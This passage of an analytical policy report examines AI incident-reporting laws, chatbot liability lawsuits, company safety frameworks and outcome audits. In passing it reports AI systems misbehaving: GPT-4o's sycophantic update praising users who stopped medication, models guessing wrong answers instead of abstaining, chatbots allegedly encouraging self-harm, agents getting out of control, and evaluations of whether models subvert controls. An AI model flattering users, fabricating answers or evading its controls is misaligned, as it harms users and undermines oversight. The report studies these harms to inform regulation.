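| EU AI Act, serious incident | Counts each death, if the Act covers the system | Probably does not count them |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Might cover the risk | Might cover the risk |

Under the California and New York laws, the overdoses meet neither part of the definition. Each incident kills one person, and bad medical advice is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. Even if a faulty update killed all 500 users on the same afternoon, the developer would not have to report it as a catastrophic risk. The delays are excluded for the same reasons. In this example, the laws therefore cover neither the diffuse harm nor the traceable harm, because both come from an ordinary consumer product.

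The European rule for serious incidents does distinguish between the overdoses and the deaths after a delay. The company could easily connect each overdose to a saved conversation. Each death after a delay has only a 9% chance of being due to the chatbot, which is hardly a reasonable likelihood, so the company could decide that it doesn't have to report those deaths. Requiring a causal link thus raises the same problem of proving specific causation that victims face in court.

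The words "single incident" matter more when the conduct is on SB 53's list. Suppose a criminal instructs an AI agent to attack hospitals and then leaves it unsupervised. Over a year, it disables equipment at 500 hospitals, killing one patient at each. These are cyberattacks, and they kill far more than 50 people. Whether SB 53 counts them as a catastrophe depends on whether a court treats the whole campaign as a single incident, a term the law does not define.

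An earlier draft dealt with this case more clearly. In July 2025, the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final law lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 but dropped "scheme, or course of conduct".

### Adding up small incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined how well reporting rules detect harms that build up. They designed criteria based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, then applied them to ten incidents. They found that existing AI rules assess each incident separately, and that SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together.

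One of Gomez and colleagues' cases involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. At the peak, its users were creating about 6,700 sexualized images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image alone might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to alert authorities, while millions of images together would score 4 or 5. They caught the case with their own criteria because they grouped incidents with the same underlying cause.

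The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to count computer failures with the same root cause together. If a payment system fails twice within six months for the same reason, the bank may have to report the failures as one major incident, even if neither would have qualified as major alone.

A rule like this would work for the overdoses, which share an obvious cause: the chatbot failed to check doses. It would not work for the delays, because the company cannot tell which 500 of the 5,500 deaths to add together. For continuing harms of this kind, Gomez and colleagues propose a different trigger, an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of the harm among users. Someone would have to monitor all users to detect such a rise.

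Ten incidents are too few to show how often the rules miss serious harm. The researchers also had to judge the severity of each case themselves, and other assessors might disagree. But their finding that SB 53 has no rule for adding up incidents comes from the law's text and does not depend on those judgments.

### Why lawmakers chose a single event

The drafters of SB 53 relied on a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after he vetoed a stricter bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that lawmakers concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the three kinds of conduct in terms of marginal risk. Designing a pathogen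 or launching a large cyberattack used to require an expert, and an advanced model might remove that obstacle.

This argument explains the list of conduct better than it explains the single incident. The extra deaths from delayed diagnosis are also a marginal risk, since they would not have happened without the chatbot.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that legislators narrowed several definitions to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm.

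There are also good practical arguments for an event threshold. A developer can recognize an attack on a power station and report it within 15 days, whereas a rise in late diagnoses has no date of discovery until someone completes a study. An emergency agency can also respond to an attack while it is happening. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes that the experts themselves warned that it is hard to define an "adverse event" clearly and to find enough government staff to monitor reports. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

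One of the experts' main arguments for making AI developers disclose their research on risks was that the tobacco industry hid what it knew about lung cancer. Smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but because they die one at a time and over decades, a harm that followed the same pattern would not count as catastrophic under SB 53's event threshold.

Lawmakers have addressed some of these harms. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, even if no single large event has occurred. That total does not show whether the chatbots caused any of the crises.

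### What the companies' own safety frameworks cover

The laws focus on catastrophes, much as the companies' own rules do. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced SB 53, described it as turning developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework setting out which dangerous capabilities they would test for and what they would do if a model had them.

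OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. In 2024, the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three categories. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and set formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that can improve itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

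The new version also explained how OpenAI chose what to track. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The medical chatbot's harm would not qualify, because it involves fewer deaths, takes effect slowly and is hard to measure before release. The company could also still fix the chatbot once it found the problem.

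Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The addition covered models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. DeepMind said it built on its research into how AI systems manipulate people. The threshold still required severe, large-scale harm and concerned deliberate misuse more than a product's slow effect on ordinary users.

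Anthropic's October 2024 framework set thresholds for models that could help create weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Companies revise these frameworks often, and SB 53 now requires large developers to review theirs every year and publish a reason for any material change.

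Liability alone probably does not explain the companies' choices about manipulation, since they face much the same courts and chose differently within six months. All three have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists large-scale manipulation as one of its four main risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By signing, they agreed to assess manipulation even if their own frameworks left it out.

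The research behind the frameworks may also have influenced their scope. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed 3,555 papers and found that AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate dangers from new capabilities, while AI ethics researchers focus more on injustice and harms people already experience. They classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. A company that recruits its safety staff from only one field may unintentionally overlook some harms, as the neglect view would predict.

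Companies do study some diffuse harms outside their frameworks. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues also describe an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had the potential to seriously undermine users' ability to judge or act for themselves, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Neither company had to publish these results, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the steering view. But a rise in either rate would not by itself be a reportable incident under SB 53, however many users it affected.

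## How AI products changed after traceable and untraceable harms

The steering view is a claim about what companies build, so we cannot settle it from their filings and safety frameworks. If traceability shapes design, developers would be expected to fix a failure that lawyers can trace to them sooner than an equally serious one that nobody can trace. Outsiders can check this prediction against the dates of product changes.

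### Two deaths with transcripts

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT.

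A teenager's suicide usually has several possible causes, and researchers would need to study a great many users to find out whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. Saved conversations gave the families more specific evidence. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines, quotes Adam's chats at length, some timestamped to the minute. According to Tech Policy Press, the suit also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family's lawyers can therefore argue that the company's own system had detected the danger.

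A transcript can help the defendant too. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he described having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The transcripts don't show what Adam would have done without the chatbot.

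The company also holds the chat records and can try to control who reads them. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but she could not, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets.

These deaths are attributable harms that grew out of accumulative ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and used Setzer's death as a worked example. It points out that months of conversation can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. If Setzer had instead become lonelier and done badly at school, the same conversations would probably never have reached a court.

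### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Such features take more than a day to build, so the company had probably started work before the suit, but it did not release them until eight months after the death.

The company made the bigger change a year later, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters starting November 25 (Nolan, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions growing pressure from lawmakers as well as the lawsuits. The chief executive denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the ban and pointed to the unknown long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers. On that account, the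 ban was a response to diffuse harm.

Serious problems remained after the earlier measures. A lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general cites conversations from 2025 in which Character.ai's chatbots allegedly encouraged users, including children, to starve or injure themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behavior in October 2026, after further safety changes.

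The Raines' suit asked OpenAI for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI released parental controls on September 29, 2025, 34 days after the suit and five and a half months after Adam's death. In January 2026, it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

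As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). The most important ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and the case ended in October without a trial on what caused the death.

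Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs as a cause, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. The company hopes to sell the business and will close the platform if it finds no suitable buyer, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its list of creditors already has more than 200 entries, so a user who discovers a slow-developing harm years from now may find no money left to collect.

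OpenAI faces 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The company argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from strict product liability. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another recent case, which closely resembles the painkiller overdose in the medical chatbot example. A woman with epilepsy died, and her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off her anti-seizure medicine.

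State governments have started to sue over more diffuse harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida filed a similar one. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading customers about safety. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, they can try to prove this without showing what made any one person ill. They also allege harm to critical thinking, and say that some of OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion to make them dependent.

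### Flattery

Sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its users, is usually a diffuse harm, because a person who makes a slightly worse decision after a model calls their idea brilliant rarely connects the decision to the praise.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. Users posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business plans and applauding people who had stopped taking their medicine. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, before anyone had sued over it.

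The company explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. In a trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the measurements it had. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which effort goes to the tasks that are measured.

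OpenAI took longer to reduce the model's ordinary level of flattery. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Other developers' models were sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

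A developer therefore has a commercial reason to keep some flattery, whether or not anyone can trace the harm. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of replacing it with GPT-5 because so many users complained. It did not permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could now relax some restrictions. He promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. On the steering view, a company would act in much the same way, guarding against the crises that lead to lawsuits while restoring the warmth that might slowly make people dependent. But Altman said he was responding to what users wanted, which is believable given the complaints over GPT-5.

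### Emotional dependence

OpenAI began publishing research on dependence before the Raines sued. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Neither the assigned format (text or one of two voices) nor the kind of conversation significantly affected the 981 participants' loneliness or dependence.

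That result does not rule out small effects. For an outcome on a scale, the sample-size formula for drug trials becomes *n* = 16 / *d*², where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With about 327 people using each of the three formats, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. It would have needed about 9,500 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the 0.041 that Allcott and colleagues found for Instagram. Every group also used a chatbot, so the experiment could not measure the effect of using one.

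In a companion study, OpenAI's researchers analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment, a pattern similar to the one in the sycophancy experiments. A company that trains its models on such ratings could make dependence worse without intending to.

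In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis in a given week. It estimated that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% is 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

OpenAI said its latest update had reduced poor responses in such conversations by 65–80%. It also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The change came seven months after the experiment with MIT but only two months after the Raines' lawsuit, so the dates do not show whether the research or the lawsuit prompted it.

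### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

A chatbot can make up an answer instead of stating that it doesn't have one. A wrong date or dosage may do a little harm, and the person who relied on it may never trace that harm to the chatbot. Made-up answers are fairly easy to measure, unlike dependence.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and calculates how often they guess when they cannot give the right answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. At these rates, if GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed to answer 400 questions correctly, Astra would give 236 wrong answers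 and Argon would give 16.

Such a wide range among leading models suggests that developers can change the rate, though a model that guesses less will also miss some answers it would have guessed correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explained the incentive to guess in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." A model with a 20% chance of being right would average 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

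OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models. On one test of facts, the older model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The older model would rank higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

OpenAI's own researchers had described the problem 14 months before November 2026, so simple ignorance cannot explain its high rate that month. The steering view doesn't explain the range of rates well either, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face much the same law and wrong answers from their models are about equally hard to trace. The companies may have chosen to give up different amounts of accuracy.

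False statements about named people are much easier to trace, and OpenAI has treated at least some of them differently. In 2023, an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write his name. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Edwards, 2024) reports the same behavior for a handful of other names, including that of a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

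This closely resembles the example of a developer that blocks accusations against named people and does nothing about small errors in everyone else's answers. OpenAI stopped a failure that could lead to a lawsuit without fixing the underlying fault. But a company that fixed whatever it could fix quickly would have done the same, because an engineer can block a name in minutes, while nobody knew how to stop a model from inventing facts.

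### Driver assistance and the last second before a crash

Driver-assistance software steers and brakes while a person supervises. If it hands back control just before a collision, the company might be able to say that the driver was in charge at the moment of impact. In June 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact.

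Some critics concluded that Tesla had designed the system to shift the blame, but NHTSA made no such finding. Autopilot turns off when the driver brakes or takes the wheel, as people do when they see a crash coming, and it may also disengage when it can't handle a situation. Disengaging would do little to hide a crash, because since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla's own safety statistics include crashes in which Autopilot turned off up to five seconds before impact.

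NHTSA found a larger gap in Tesla's crash data. In April 2024, it wrote that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported US crashes, so Tesla could not calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot. NHTSA did not determine whether Tesla had a reason for leaving the gap.

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* heard a dispute over crash data. In April 2019, the driver of a Model S in Florida dropped his phone and reached for it while Autopilot was on. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

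Tesla said for years that it did not have key data from the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash. Then a hacker found it* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. He found that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla's lawyers told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not hidden anything on purpose.

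In August 2025, the jury found that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury did not have to decide why the car deleted its copy of the data. Engineers often save space by erasing a file after uploading it, but here the deletion left Tesla with the only readily accessible copy. The missing data hurt the company instead of protecting it, since Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

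### Do companies fix traceable harms faster?

| Harm | What revealed it | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a Character.AI user, February 2024 | Saved chats | Limits on sexual chats with minors, October 2024 | 8 months after the death, same day as the lawsuit |
| The same death | Saved chats | No open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | 21 months after the death, 13 months after the lawsuit |
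| Death of a ChatGPT user, April 2025 | Saved chats | Parental controls, September 2025 | 5½ months after the death, 34 days after the lawsuit |
| Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles | Crash reports | Recall of two million cars, December 2023 | 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation |
| Sudden increase in GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users' screenshots | Withdrawal of the update | 3 days after release |
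| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | OpenAI's research, March 2025 | New standard safety tests, October 2025 | 7 months after the research |
| Guessing in place of "I don't know" | Tests of factual knowledge | No common response | Rates up to 59%, 14 months after OpenAI explained the incentive |

In these cases, companies did not consistently respond faster when the harm was easier to trace. OpenAI responded fastest to a diffuse harm, while Tesla took more than two years to recall its cars after fatal crashes that police and regulators could easily connect to them. The comparison is rough because these are well-known cases and each delay is measured from a different kind of event.

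Severity explains part of the pattern. A death is worse than a flattering answer, and a company that learns of one has reason to fear that another user is in immediate danger. But severity does not explain why OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days while Tesla took 28 months. Ease of repair explains that difference better. OpenAI only had to restore the previous version, whereas Tesla had to make distracted drivers pay attention without making Autopilot so annoying that they stopped using it.

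Harms that are easy to trace are often also easier to fix. A transcript that shows a jury what a chatbot wrote also lets an engineer reproduce the failure and test a fix. Even a company that never thought about lawsuits would therefore tend to fix traceable harms first, leaving diffuse ones to accumulate, as the neglect view predicts.

The dates suggest that lawsuits matter. Character.AI announced changes on the day it first appeared in court over a death, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published a blog post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Both companies could have made these changes earlier. But lawsuits also bring publicity and attention from lawmakers, so the timing does not show that the companies feared damages most.

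### Is there evidence of a motive?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published research on their own users counts against the steering view, because by Wagner's reasoning it gives their opponents evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' lawsuits already cite OpenAI's own admissions about a different kind of failure, an incident in which its AI agents got out of control. However, the companies' studies count users who show signs of trouble. They don't measure how many of those users the product harmed, which plaintiffs would most need to know.

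The decline in medical disclaimers is also hard to explain on the steering view. A sentence telling users to see a doctor takes almost no effort to add and could help a company defend itself after an overdose. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) compared how successive generations of chatbots answered the same medical questions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Developers may have decided that users ignore such warnings or that the terms of service give enough protection. But if fear of traceable harm governed their designs, disclaimers should have been among the last features to disappear.

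The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI made a similar choice in May 2024. Five days before launching GPT-4o, the company allegedly dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to stay in the conversation instead. If so, OpenAI made a highly traceable failure more likely. The family's lawyers would gain from proving the worst possible motive, and they allege that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged and beat its competitors.

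As of early December 2026, no public document appears to show an AI developer choosing a design because its failures would be hard to trace. Such a document might compare two designs with similar expected harm and recommend the one that would produce fewer identifiable victims. A message proposing to delete chats sooner because families were using them in court would also be strong evidence of the same motive in record-keeping. A general policy of deleting chats would not be strong evidence, because it also protects privacy.

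Researchers could also look for a change in traceability that had nothing to do with the product, as Sun did with the wind. From May to September 2025, a court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order did not cover business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. If OpenAI fixed failures faster for ordinary users during those months but not for these businesses, traceability would be a likely explanation. The test would be weak, though, because OpenAI kept the chats for the copyright case, and people harmed by ChatGPT could not simply ask to see them.

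## Audits that measure harm across a population, and liability based on them

A court may be able to learn that a chatbot caused about ten of 110 deaths even if it cannot tell which ten. Learning this requires comparing the chatbot's users with similar people who did not use it, or who used a safer version. The court then needs a legal rule that makes the company pay for ten deaths without requiring the court to decide whose deaths they were.

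An outcome audit makes this comparison, but most existing audits examine outputs or paperwork instead. In an output audit, doctors might grade the chatbot's answers to a thousand medical questions. In a paperwork audit, accountants might check that the company assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. The soothing chatbot could pass both, because no single answer is plainly wrong and the company's files may be in order.

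### How an outcome audit works

The auditor starts by choosing which harm to count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest writing a question that specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. For the medical chatbot, the question might be how many of its adult users die in a year from diseases in which a few days' delay matters.

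If the company chooses which outcome to measure, it can pick one that will look good, such as users' satisfaction with the answers. Even an independent auditor should commit to a short list of outcomes before seeing any data, because testing 20 outcomes with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce about one false alarm on average, even if the product were harmless.

Counting published incidents is a poor substitute for a population-wide audit. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching reports from 2024, covering two cases, and 12 from 2025, covering between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Nearly all of the increase came from a few reports that described many users at once. Databases built from news stories also tend to miss slow and diffuse harms, and a rise in reports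 may only mean that more people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues therefore make separate estimates of the harm and the number of people exposed to it. If the plausible range for either one spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

The auditor also needs a comparison group. The best method is a random holdout, in which the company keeps a randomly chosen group of users on a different version of the product. Random assignment should make large groups alike in other ways. A staged rollout, in which a new version reaches some regions before others, takes less extra work because companies often do it anyway, but it can only detect harms that appear before the last region gets the new version. Researchers without the company's help have to match users with nonusers of similar age, health and income, and can never be sure that they matched people on everything that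 matters.

Finally, the auditor adds up the harm, including losses too small for any one user to notice, and publishes the total. Because an overall figure can hide severe harm to a few people, the auditor should also name some vulnerable groups in advance and report on them separately. The company should have no power to stop publication, or it could suppress unfavorable audits.

### Counting the deaths from delay

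Suppose 200 million people use the medical chatbot. For a year, the company gives a random 20 million of them a plainer version that tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor soon. The other 180 million keep the soothing version. The auditor picks 20 million of those at random and uses death records to count how many in each group died of the listed diseases. About 15 million users in each group would be enough, by the sample-size formula for drug trials.

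The auditor finds 2,200 deaths among the users of the soothing version and 2,000 among the users of the plainer one, an excess of 200. Some of that difference could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is roughly the square root of their sum, √4,200, or about 65. The 95% range extends about two standard deviations on either side of 200, from 73 to 327 extra deaths. The soothing version has nine times as many users as the auditor counted, so the best estimate for all of them is 1,800 extra deaths, with a range of about 660 to 2,940.

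The auditor has to count deaths among everyone in each group, including people without a diagnosis. The soothing version delays diagnoses, so a comparison limited to diagnosed patients would leave out some of the people that version harmed most.

The company should ask users for consent to use their death records before assigning the versions, so that the same kinds of people agree in both groups. The auditor must also approve the plainer version, because the company could shrink the measured excess by making that version almost as soothing as the original. It would be wrong to let the experiment run for the full year if the early results looked bad, so an outcome audit would need an independent board that can stop it early, as drug trials have.

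### What European and New York auditors check

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the Act, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental health. The auditor does not have to measure those effects, so the audit is largely a review of paperwork. The company also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor relies partly on these to decide what counts as compliance.

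The platform chooses and pays the auditor, although the fee is not allowed to depend on the result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a similar arrangement in Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

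The Digital Services Act's data access rules could reveal more about users. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study risks to the public in the EU. One example the European Commission gives is the results of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. Such a test is a random holdout that the company has already run. However, researchers cannot make a platform run a new test or record an outcome it did not measure, and platforms can object that a request would expose trade secrets. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

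New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since July 2023, comes closer to measuring a statistical harm. An employer that screens candidates with such software must have an independent auditor calculate how often it selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 / 50, or 0.7. A rejected woman could not discover this disparity from her own application. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to check whether the software rejected people who would have done the job well.

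Employers also decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. An employer whose audit shows a bad ratio has an incentive to conclude that the law does not cover it.

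### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report that the six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

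Anthropic had broader rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

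OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

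Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

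Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that the assessors have narrow assignments and cannot read employees' Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

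As the organizations have described them, none of these projects measures what happens to users. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Transluce will examine tests for manipulation, but such tests measure how a model behaves, not whether its users end up worse off. Evaluators inside a company would still be well placed to run an outcome audit, because they could find out which A/B tests the company had already run and which outcomes it had left out.

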